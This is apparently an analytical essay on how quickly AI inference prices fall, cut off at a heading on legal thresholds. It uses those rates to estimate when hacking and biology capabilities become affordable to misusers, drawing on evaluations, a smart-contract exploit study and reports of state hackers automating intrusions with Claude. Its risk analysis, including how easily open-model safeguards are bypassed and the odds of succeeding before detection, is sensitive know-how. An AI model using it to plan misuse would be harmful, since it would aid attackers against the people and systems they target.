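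The blog Conversable Economist objects that quality adjustment measures what producers supply, not how much buyers value it. A faster or more capable model may be worth little more to someone whose old model was good enough, so 2,000 percent more output doesn't mean 2,000 percent more value. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. As an upper bound, they estimate that AI would have added 2 percentage points to real US GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if all quality gains had passed into final goods and services.

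The price index may also exaggerate the growth in output. It follows the cheapest model in each tier, but many customers pay more. Zhang and colleagues found that the average price paid per token on the same marketplace fell only 17 percent a year. The index also uses the price of input tokens, although most of the cost of reasoning models comes from output tokens. Finally, it chains monthly comparisons in a market where customers switch quickly, so it could suffer from chain drift, which a multilateral version would reveal.

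Another check is to compare output with computing power. Physical computing capacity roughly tripled in 2024, so a 39-fold rise in inference output means each unit of computing produced about 12 times as much as in 2023. Smaller models and better software could account for much of that, but so could falling profit margins, which lower prices without increasing output. Korinek and McKelvey assume margins were stable but acknowledge that they have little data on them.

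They argue that growth would still be extraordinary if the quality adjustment were somewhat too large. They are probably right about the direction, but the size of the growth depends heavily on the price index. With Roodman and Bye's thirteenfold yearly price fall, inference output would have grown about 32-fold in 2024. With Zhu's 40 percent fall, which covers a later period, it would have grown about fourfold.

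## Why published rates disagree and what drives the fall

Published estimates of the yearly fall in price range from 7 percent to 900-fold. They cover different months, and some measure the price per token while others measure the price of a finished answer.

| Estimate | Period | Unit | Method | Log rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | Token | Each model against itself | 0.07 |
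| Zhu, lower threshold | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | Token | Lowest price | 0.46 |
| Zhu, main estimate | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | Token | Hedonic, equal weights | 0.51 |
| OECD, language models | Jan 2024–Apr 2026 | Token | Quality-adjusted index | 0.72 |
| Zhu, higher threshold | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | Token | Lowest price | 0.84 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Feb 2024–Oct 2026 | Token | Hedonic, token weights | 1.24 |
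| Gundlach and colleagues | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | Benchmark run | Regression on efficient models | 1.5–2.5 |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023–2026 | Benchmark question | Cheapest route | 2.56 |
| CatalystNeuro | Aug 2025–Aug 2026 | Task | Cheapest route | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 study | Nov 2021–Feb 2025 | Token | Cheapest route | 2.2–6.8 |

Zhu's main rate differs from Roodman and Bye's by 2.05 in natural logs per year. Over the 18 months that Zhu studied, a price falling at the slower rate would end at 47 percent of its starting level, while one falling at the faster rate would end at 2 percent.

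### Cost per benchmark run, 2024 to 2025

Gundlach and colleagues found a rate between those two, and their paper gives enough detail to show how much the method matters. They collected prices from Artificial Analysis pages saved by the Internet Archive, taking the lowest input and output price that any host charged for each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used when Epoch AI ran it on GPQA Diamond, on mock problems for the AIME mathematics competition, and on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A model gets a new entry whenever its price changes, so GPQA Diamond has 138 entries from 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified has only 21 from 19.

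For each benchmark they fit

log cost = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × years + error

At a constant score, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. The main sample leaves out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one.

| Benchmark | Efficient models (90% interval) | All models | Efficient open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8-fold | 4.6-fold |
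| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0-fold | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | 1.6-fold | too few models |

The paper's headline figure of a five- to tenfold fall is rounded from the first column of results. The interval for SWE-bench Verified is wide enough to include a rise in cost.

Gundlach and colleagues also sorted the GPQA Diamond scores into ranges and tracked the cheapest models in each. Costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest range and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. For scores between 40 and 60 percent, a straight line fits badly because the cost dropped suddenly.

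They left out price rises, which mostly happened when a cheap host stopped offering an old model. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring technical progress, but someone still using the old model had to pay more.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for finding smaller price falls than Epoch AI did in 2025: they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data start in April 2024, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. The number of models is the most convincing reason, since Epoch AI's 900-fold figure comes from just four models. The start date is a weak reason, because Epoch AI found its fastest falls in the last year of its data, most of which Gundlach and colleagues also cover, and not in the earlier period when they suggest the technology's newness may have made prices fall unusually fast. Counting tokens matters for models that reason at length,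 but Roodman and Bye count them too and still find a thirteenfold fall.

Thirteenfold may even be consistent with the data that Gundlach and colleagues used. Their regression treats each score as an exact measure of capability. As with Zhu's capability estimates, noise in the scores flattens the link between score and cost, which makes the fall look too slow. For another purpose, the paper also fits the reverse regression, of score on cost and time. On GPQA Diamond, efficient models gained 0.68 logits a year at constant cost and 0.57 logits for every tenfold increase in cost. A year of progress was therefore worth 0.68/0.57, or about 1.2, tenfold increases, which is a 16-fold fall in cost. The same calculation gives 29-fold for mock AIME and 17-fold for SWE-bench Verified. (It assumes logarithms to base 10. The paper doesn't state the base, but natural logarithms would contradict its other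 results.)

The reverse regression attributes all the error to the scores, so it probably overstates the fall. If the true rate lies between the two regressions' estimates, costs fell 5- to 16-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12- to 29-fold on mock AIME, and both ranges include 13-fold.

While a fixed score got cheaper, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, although each of those trends is based on only five to seven record-setting models. Higher spending accompanied about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond. Efficient models gained 1.30 logits a year overall, enough to go from 50 to 79 percent, but only 0.68 logits at constant cost, enough to go from 50 to 66 percent. On mock AIME, holding cost constant lowers the yearly gain much less, from 2.6 logits to 2.2. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful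 attempts, improved mathematics and coding without directly raising the cost of use.

### From 0.51 to 2.56

Zhu's rate averages over the whole market, including expensive models that few people need, but this explains at most a sixth of the gap. Zhu's lowest-price series fell by only 0.46 a year for models above the median capability in January 2025, and by 0.84 for models above the 75th percentile. Using these series instead changes Zhu's rate by −0.05 or +0.33.

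These two series are fragile. In January 2025, only 14 models met the lower threshold and 7 met the higher one. The higher threshold's rate ranges from 0.22 to 1.45 across Zhu's draws of the capability scores, but even 1.45 is far below 2.56. The data of Gundlach and colleagues may show an effect of similar size, since restricting the sample to efficient models raises the log rate by about 0.3 on GPQA Diamond and 0.5 on mock AIME.

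The age of the capability level probably matters more. Half or a quarter of the models on sale in January 2025 were already above Zhu's thresholds, so those levels weren't new. Roodman and Bye include levels that a model had only just reached, where costs fall 75-fold a year. For two-year-old levels, their log rate is 1.55. If costs at Zhu's levels fall at that rate, age accounts for about 1.0 of the gap, and 0.7 to 1.1 remains after also taking the cheapest model.

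The score ranges on GPQA Diamond show a similar pattern. Falls of 31-fold and 1.7-fold are log rates of 3.4 and 0.5. The gap between these two rates, from one dataset, is larger than the gap between Zhu's rate and Roodman and Bye's. The lower rate is close to Zhu's 0.46. On mock AIME, models that cost $0.10 to run matched what $1.00 models had achieved about three months earlier.

Starting in 2023 instead of 2025 doesn't seem to explain much of the difference between the rates. When Zhu extended the hedonic index back to February 2024 with a single regression for the whole period, the rate dropped to 0.26. The end date could matter more, because Zhu's series stops in July 2026 and probably misses OpenAI's 80 percent price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna at the end of that month. If Luna at its new price set the lowest cost at the end of Roodman and Bye's three-year series, the cut would raise the yearly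 log rate by as much as 0.54.

Token counts may account for much of the rest, but they can raise or lower the rate. Typical answers are getting longer, so their cost falls more slowly than the price of a token. But a newer model may reach the same score as an older one with far fewer tokens.

An index of prices per token doesn't measure savings from using fewer tokens, which contributed to the fall from $0.30 to $0.0004 a question on GPQA Diamond. Even if the model that started the series had cost as much as o1 ($60 per million output tokens, against Luna's $1.20), the price per token would have fallen only 50-fold. The other 14.5-fold would have to come from using fewer tokens. If the series started with the cheaper o3-mini, the saving in tokens must have been larger.

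Roodman's method also picks the cheapest reasoning effort and token limit for each model. In Zhu's data, a model's list price is the same at every effort setting, so savings from turning the effort down don't show up in the index. The model with the lowest price per token may be the wrong one to follow, since Zou found that it could cost up to 28 times as much to run as a model with a higher list price.

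How the remaining 0.7 to 1.1 divides among dates, tokens and reasoning effort is unknown. Zhu's cost-per-task data cover too little of Roodman's study to settle this, with only 14 of the 87 models on its cost frontier and 54 of its 578 monthly observations. Roodman and Bye have published their data and code, so someone could recalculate their rate with one effort setting per model, then with price per token instead of cost per question, and then for only January 2025 to July 2026.

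Korinek and McKelvey's index of the lowest prices per token falls 35-fold a year, while Zhu's lowest-price series fall only 1.6- and 2.3-fold. Korinek and McKelvey add each new top tier to their index soon after it launches, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Hardware, algorithms and competition

A price can fall because running a model costs less or because the seller accepts a smaller margin. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues look at open models alone. Anyone with suitable chips can host an open model, so rivals should soon undercut a host that charges a large markup, and the price should stay close to cost.

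The paper divides the fall in open-model prices by the yearly improvement in chips and attributes the rest to algorithms, which here means every technical improvement other than better chips, including better training data. It attributes any extra fall in closed-model prices to competition. The table uses all efficient models for that comparison because the paper doesn't list closed models separately.

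| Factor per year | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition (all models ÷ open models) | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms (remainder) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The total fall is the product of the first three factors. On a log scale, algorithms account for about 70 percent of the fall on GPQA Diamond and 48 percent on mock AIME. Threefold a year is also close to common estimates of algorithmic progress in training.

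In their earlier post, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues distinguish two kinds of improvement. Developers can reach the same quality with fewer active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, or hosts can make each parameter cheaper to run. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, reduces both active and total parameters.

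### Testing the threefold estimate

Gundlach and colleagues divide by a hardware factor of 1.43, as if the cost of a given performance fell by 30 percent a year. But the source they cite is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which would be a factor of 1.30. The choice of factor matters little. Algorithms contribute about 3.6-fold with 1.30, and about 3.1-fold with Epoch AI's newer estimate that performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year.

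Arithmetic per dollar may be the wrong measure of a chip, however, because running a model also depends on how fast the chip can move data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, about 1.8 times the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity. If the value of a dollar's worth of chips rose by the same extra factor, hardware would contribute about 2.6-fold a year and algorithms only about 1.8-fold. This split is speculative, since the estimate measures capacity rather than price and may include some gains from better software.

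Sampling error is also large. After the hardware adjustment, the 90 percent interval for algorithmic progress runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4-fold to 7.9-fold on mock AIME. The estimate also depends on including only efficient models. Across all open models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than better chips alone should have produced. Gundlach and colleagues reasonably point out that many developers design for speed or for other skills, so the threefold estimate describes the most efficient models rather than typical ones.

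The earlier post estimated a 3- to 4-fold fall from a regression on open models, and about a 12-fold fall from following the cheapest open model in each score range. Neither figure needed a hardware adjustment, because the post used current prices for every model, and hosts run old and new models on the same chips. The post measures the price of tokens and covers a different benchmark, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the later threefold estimate. Still, they show that the choice of method can change the result by a factor of three or more.

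The estimate for competition is the least secure. Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months to a year, so they reach each level when it is older and its price is falling more slowly. In Roodman and Bye's figures, the log rate drops by about 0.7 for every six months of age, so a six-month lag could make open-model prices fall half as fast, in fold terms, without any difference in competition. That would explain most of the 2.5-fold estimate on mock AIME, though falling margins may be one reason price declines slow with age.

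The figure for algorithms may also include the effects of competition. Developers of open models often charge much more for them than other hosts do, according to the earlier post. If more hosts enter the market and the lowest price drops towards cost, the calculation counts that drop as technical progress.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports a more extreme split, attributing about 104 percent of the fall in costs to productivity and −0.9 percent to hardware. It also finds that competition began to drive price declines after May 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. The paper's year-by-year productivity index compares a model's quality with its price, so a cut in margins looks the same as a technical improvement. The evidence for the May 2024 break is also weak. The paper tested many dates and reported the one with the strongest result, so a break that strong is more likely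 to appear by chance than the stated probability suggests. The decomposition is therefore not a good reason to dismiss hardware's contribution.

### Which parts could stop or reverse

Competition can lower prices only until they reach cost. If prices had already reached cost on mock AIME, the yearly fall would slow from 11.7-fold to 4.7-fold. Margins could also grow again if a few companies came to dominate the market, but the market has recently become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65 to 34 percent as rivals entered.

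If AI companies were selling tokens below cost, part of the fall in prices would be temporary. Wickham (2026), in *How much do tokens really cost?*, looks for evidence of this in the prices of Kimi K3, an open model that many companies host. Wickham finds it nearly as good as the leading closed models, and thinks AI companies mostly don't subsidise tokens, though the price of an open model doesn't show any closed developer's margin.

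If AI companies covered their costs three years ago and now spend two dollars to serve each dollar of sales, adding their losses to prices would lower the yearly log rate of decline by 0.23, from 2.56 to 2.33, which is still a tenfold fall each year. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article had expected the price curve to be much flatter with the losses included.

Technical gains are harder to reverse. Once a cheap open model exists, anyone can keep a copy and run it, even if its hosts raise their prices or stop offering it. Chips can become more expensive for a time if demand exceeds supply, but the improved designs remain.

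Technical progress can slow down, though. Denain, writing for Epoch AI, expects that below some number of parameters a model is too small to be a good general agent, however well its developer trains it.

Shorter answers can also save only so much. If a GPQA Diamond question is 250 tokens long, the cost of processing it with Luna is $0.00005 at the reduced price, an eighth of the total cost of $0.0004 per question. Even an answer with no reasoning could therefore lower the cost only about eightfold, unless the price per token also fell.

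The evidence on whether a slowdown has begun is mixed. In mid-2025, Gundlach and colleagues thought prices across all models were already falling more slowly, and Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. But CatalystNeuro finds that the decline in cost per task was accelerating in August 2026. If algorithms and margins stopped changing and only chips improved, by 49 percent a year, a tenfold price fall would take nearly six years, compared with 11 months if prices fell thirteenfold a year.

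## When dangerous capabilities become cheap enough for wide misuse

A log rate can be turned into a date with two more numbers. Suppose a dangerous task costs C on the first model able to do it, and this cost falls at a log rate of r. After t years, the task costs C × e^(−rt). Setting this equal to B, the most a misuser can spend, and solving for t gives the waiting time:

T = ln(C/B) / r

In Denain's example for Epoch AI, the price falls a hundredfold, from $50,000 to $500. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so this would take 1.8 years if the price fell thirteenfold a year, 2.9 years if it fell fivefold a year, and 9 years at Zhu's main log rate of 0.51 a year.

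The wait is only about 1.4 years if the fall starts at 75-fold a year and then slows, as Roodman and Emberson found for newly reached levels in the study that Roodman and Bye summarized. This assumes that the annual rate, in natural logs, declines evenly from 4.32 to 1.55 over two years, so the total fall after t years is 4.32t − 0.69t² in natural logs. The table assumes the rate then stays at 1.55.

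| Yearly fall | Cost is 10 times the budget | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold, slowing to 4.7-fold | 0.6 years | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Thirteenfold | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Fivefold | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 1.7-fold (log rate 0.51) | 4.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 18.1 |

The slowing path is quicker than a steady thirteenfold fall until the cost has to drop about 1,100-fold, and slower beyond that.

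The wait depends much more on how fast costs fall than on the starting cost. If costs fall thirteenfold a year, a first model that costs twice as much as expected makes the wait only about three months longer. Using Zhu's rate instead of thirteenfold makes the wait five times as long. Zhu's rate is an average over the whole market, but someone seeking to misuse AI can choose the cheapest model that works, so the faster rates are better for estimating this wait.

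Testers may not notice a capability when it first appears. If they spend at most M per task, they discover it only once its cost has fallen to M, which leaves a warning time of ln(M/B)/r. If the cost falls thirteenfold a year, testers who spend up to $5,000 per task get 0.9 years of warning before the task costs $500, half of what they would get by spending up to $50,000. Testers who spend no more than the misuser get no warning. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier estimates that thorough testing might cost millions of dollars a year and argues that without it, the effects of capabilities that will soon be cheap will be hard to foresee.

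### Many misusers with different budgets

Wide misuse depends on how many people can pay. As an invented example, suppose potential misusers have a median budget of $500 and that the logarithms of their budgets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, so that one standard deviation is a factor of 7.4. The share who can afford the task after t years is

Φ((rt − ln(C/500)) / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With C = $50,000, the shares are:

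| Years after the capability appears | Thirteenfold a year | Fivefold | Log rate 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 15% | 7% | 2% |
| 2 | 60% | 24% | 4% |
| 3 | 94% | 54% | 6% |

The time until the price falls to the median potential misuser's budget indicates when misuse could become common, but the first misuse could come much earlier. If there were 10,000 potential misusers, about 100 could afford the capability on the first day.

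Falling costs also give each misuser more attempts. Someone with $50,000 can try once when an attempt costs $50,000, but 100 times when it costs $500. Retries help less when a model keeps failing at the same task.

### What dangerous tasks have cost

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes hacking tests of advanced AI models in which each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens. Attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI, limited the number of turns instead. It paid less than $1 for easy tasks, up to $20 for most hard ones and nearly $100 for a few.

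At $10 an attempt, $500 buys 50 attempts, so the waiting time for a $500 budget is zero if a model can already do one of these tasks with reasonable reliability. Otherwise, a misuser with that budget has to wait for a model with the necessary skill, or for access to one, rather than for a lower price.

The required success rate has a large effect on C. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised success by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. In AISI's illustration, a model with 5 percent success at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, each success would take on average 40 million tokens with short attempts and 167 million with long ones. An attacker who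 can retry freely might therefore prefer short attempts, except on tasks that only a long attempt can solve.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks models' 80 percent time horizons on hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above that trend. But because AISI fixes the token budget and lets capability vary, its results don't show how fast a fixed level of capability gets cheaper. AISI could measure that by choosing one level, such as the 16-minute tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do, and recording the lowest cost of reaching it each month.

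AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a longer test, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. A later version finished it in six of ten.

llm-wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a secondary source, puts the cost for earlier models at about £65 an attempt. If Mythos Preview had cost the same, three successes in ten would mean about £217 per success. However, that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, or £970 to £100 per success, and Mythos may have cost more per token. Samples in this area are small. For the same simulation, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports runs with only five attempts.

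### Tokens per successful attack

The closest thing to a price series for a dangerous capability comes from a December 2025 study of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested models only in simulation. They ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, which cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 a run. GPT-5 found two exploitable contracts, at a cost of $1,738 per find, and the average simulated theft was worth $1,847.

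The average profit of $109 is too uncertain to show that such attacks make money. With only two finds, the 95 percent interval for the cost per find runs from about $480 to $14,000. The calculation also leaves out the attacker's time. However, the researchers used simple filters to choose contracts and point out that better selection would lower the cost.

Xiao and colleagues also counted the tokens that four generations of Claude models needed for a successful exploit. The median fell over just under six months, by 70.2 percent according to the main text and 65.8 percent according to a chart caption. The study reports a decline of 22 percent per generation, which seems to be 65.8 divided by three, but the compound rate is about 30 percent.

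Over a full year, the two totals would equal roughly a 9- to 11-fold fall in tokens per success, not counting any change in the price of a token. This is similar to Roodman and Emberson's 13-fold fall and Gundlach and colleagues' 5- to 10-fold fall, but it comes from half a year of one company's models and covers only the contracts they succeeded on.

Capability rose even faster. On contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, the success rate rose from 2 percent to 55.88 percent (19 of 34 contracts) in a year. The study also reports that the value of simulated thefts doubled every 1.3 months, but two contracts account for 92 percent of that value, so the doubling time is weak evidence about cost. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of an Epoch AI analysis, Mythos Preview later exploited every contract it was tested on.

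### Do rates from mathematics and science carry over?

The measured rates of price decline probably apply roughly to hacking. Roodman and Emberson found that prices fell faster in mathematics, where software can check the answers, than in games. Hacking tests can also be checked automatically, and hacking uses the same programming skills that developers sell. The token savings on smart contracts are also consistent with a fast rate. A reasonable working range for self-contained hacking tasks is therefore a fivefold to thirteenfold fall in price each year.

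It would be a mistake to use the falling price of answers to science exam questions to estimate when laboratory work in biology becomes affordable. An experiment can take days, software alone can't confirm most results, and much of the skill is manual.

Even in hacking, general capability can be a poor guide to when a dangerous capability will first appear and its price will start to fall. Epoch AI built a cyber version of its capability index from about fifteen benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, compared with two to three months for GPT-5.5. Someone relying on the earlier trend would have expected Mythos Preview's level of hacking capability about seven months too late. If the price fell thirteenfold a year, it would already have fallen 4.5-fold by then.

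The cheapest models may also be less dangerous than their test scores suggest. Denain, writing for Epoch AI, observes that small models trained heavily to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle. Such a model may pass a tidy test but fail on a real system that differs from the test.

### Costs that cheaper models don't remove

A misuser may also need equipment, materials, skilled help or stolen access. If these cost K and don't get cheaper, the model's cost has to fall to B − K, so the waiting time becomes

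T = ln(C / (B − K)) / r

If a misuser has $500 to spend and the cost of using the model falls thirteenfold each year, other costs of $400 lengthen the wait for the $50,000 task from 1.8 to 2.4 years. If the other costs are $500 or more, the misuser can never afford the task, however cheap the model gets. A more capable model can also lower these other costs, for example by replacing a skilled helper.

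*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence on skill, a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and leading AI models with safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

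Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The 95 percent interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis pooling the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

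The price of AI did not hold these novices back. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost $84 even at $60 per million, the price of o1's output tokens. Cheaper tokens would have saved that person a few dozen dollars on a project that took up to 156 hours in an equipped laboratory. Participants often failed to get correct answers from the models on the cloning task, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

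Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. They had expected 18.8 percent of people without AI and 40.4 percent of those with it to finish. Because so few in either group did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also can't show what later models can do, or what people with more practice could do with the same models. Newer biology tools make fewer errors in the kind of sequence work that many participants failed at. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone attempting real misuse would have to obtain, and they tested the steps separately rather than as one project.

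### Access controls and the risk of getting caught

A seller can keep a cheap capability from people who would misuse it by choosing its customers and blocking some requests. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it, but OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Global Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI Model* (2026) records that unauthorized users still got into the preview system.

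Competition weakened the restriction further. By the end of April, AISI had found that GPT-5.5 could also complete the simulated network attack. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it succeeded in two of ten attempts, and AISI later reported three of ten. Unlike Mythos, GPT-5.5 was already on general sale (Willison, 2026). Restricting who could buy Mythos therefore delayed wide access to that level of skill by less than a month, though safeguards may still have made GPT-5.5 harder to misuse.

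Sellers can also watch for misuse. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page describes a campaign, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a group linked to the Chinese state used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of its intrusions. The group reached roughly 30 targets before the activity was detected and blocked.

If a failed attempt can expose the attacker, cheap retries lose much of their value. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker caught. With unlimited money, the chance of succeeding before getting caught is

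p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p at 5 percent, this probability is 84 percent when q is 1 percent, 34 percent when q is 10 percent and about 10 percent when q is 50 percent. Cheaper tokens don't improve these odds. In AISI's network simulations, q is effectively zero, because there are no active defenders and models face no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

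### What incident data show

If cheap hacking skill were already causing widespread harm, more people should be reporting it. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* describes polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 that found no detectable increase in the share of US adults affected. The starting point in the title is the launch of Claude Fable 5, which Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) describes as a Mythos-class model for general use with additional safeguards.

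This is good evidence against a sudden surge over the summer, but polls can miss smaller changes. If each poll asked 1,000 people and the true rate started at 10 percent, the number of victims would have to rise by about a quarter to stand out from sampling error. The polls also don't measure attacks on companies unless the attacks affect individuals, and the first poll took place two months after the Mythos announcement. They can't show what models released after September will do, or what will happen once today's capabilities become much cheaper.

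Published reports of attacks show a rise. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* lists attacks in which attackers stated or credibly appeared to have used AI:

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did some of the attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

Part of the increase may come from greater interest in the subject, since the site counts only attacks that someone wrote about. Only about half of its entries since 2023 have the highest grade of evidence. The list is compatible with the polls, because 177 operations worldwide could seriously harm their victims without visibly affecting a survey of US adults.

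### Models that anyone can download

A seller can't refuse, monitor or cut off someone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder adds that the open models are much cheaper to run and that their safeguards are easy to bypass.

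Seller controls delay well-funded misusers most, because a misuser whom sellers refuse to serve has to wait for both an open model and an affordable price. On the price path that starts by falling 75-fold a year, a $50,000 task would cost about $12,800 after four months and $5,100 after seven. If open models followed the same path, someone with $20,000 would be able to afford the task before an open model arrived and would have to wait for the model, while someone with $500 still couldn't afford the task when the model arrived.

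With the same lag, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But if open models stayed on the ordinary trend and Mythos was seven months ahead of it, the date would be between March and June 2027. The lag in AISI's tests is an average, so it may underestimate how long open models take to catch up after an unusually large jump.

Memory limits which models people can run at home. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a well-equipped laptop. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, needs about 336 gigabytes. In a November 2026 post about interpreting model weights, Willison described running the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 on a laptop. The post shows what size of model a laptop can run, but not whether such a model can carry out a serious attack.

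Speed is another limit. If a laptop processed 500 tokens a second, counting both reading and writing, a 50-million-token attempt would take 28 hours. Someone with one target could accept that delay, though it would hinder someone planning thousands of attempts. The electricity would cost little, so once a model small enough to run on a laptop has a dangerous skill, the price of running it no longer limits misuse much.

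### Does cheaper defence cancel out cheaper attack?

The same price drops also help defenders, who can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers do. Defenders had a cost advantage in the smart-contract study, because an attacker had to spend $1,738 scanning about 1,400 contracts for each flaw found, while the owner of one contract could scan it for $1.22.

But finding a flaw is only useful if someone then fixes it. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one flawed contract, and an independent rescuer recovered the money at risk. They found no way to contact the developers of the other contract, and a real attacker took about $1,000 from it four days after the AI had found the flaw.

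Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently and each find the same percentage. As AI gets cheaper, that percentage rises for both sides. Attackers can exploit any flaw they find that a system's owner hasn't fixed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Open flaws if everyone installs every fix | Open flaws per system if a fifth of systems never do |
|---|---|---|
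| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 |

Cheaper AI weakens security at first, because attackers find many flaws that defenders have missed. Defenders later catch up, but only on systems that someone maintains. They can avoid much of this dangerous period by searching earlier or spending more than attackers. Restricted early access to a model such as Mythos was meant to let them do this.

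They have used at least some of it. Epoch AI counted about 2,500 serious vulnerabilities published by 21 major software organizations in July 2026, around five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Anthropic says its defensive programme, Project Glasswing, has found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. According to jc-aiwiki, up to $100 million in AI credits supported the programme, or at most about $10,000 per flaw. The surge therefore reflects heavy spending as well as better models. These counts don't show how many systems have received the fixes.

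Defenders can have very little time to fix a flaw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, describes a critical flaw in PHP, software that many websites run on, which several groups found in October with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The flaw could give an attacker control of the computer behind any site running an unpatched version. The plan was to distribute the fix before announcing the flaw, but the secrecy broke down more than six hours early. One software team that had heard that something was coming in PHP found the flaw itself the same night.

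Clyde & Co notes that many organizations may struggle to install fixes that quickly because they are already managing old systems, patch backlogs and complicated suppliers.

Cheaper defence is a good reason to doubt that falling prices will cause a lasting rise in successful attacks on well-maintained software. It is much less reassuring for neglected systems, where each price fall helps attackers while the fixes go uninstalled. In biology, defenders have to make and distribute tests, treatments and protective equipment, and the cost of doing so doesn't fall with the price of tokens.

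## Legal thresholds set in dollars or computing power

Most laws on advanced AI cover a model only if training it took more than a set amount of computing power. Some earlier rules also set a minimum training cost in dollars. Developers need less of both each year to reach a given level of capability, so a fixed threshold gradually comes to correspond to a more capable model.

### The rules in December 2026

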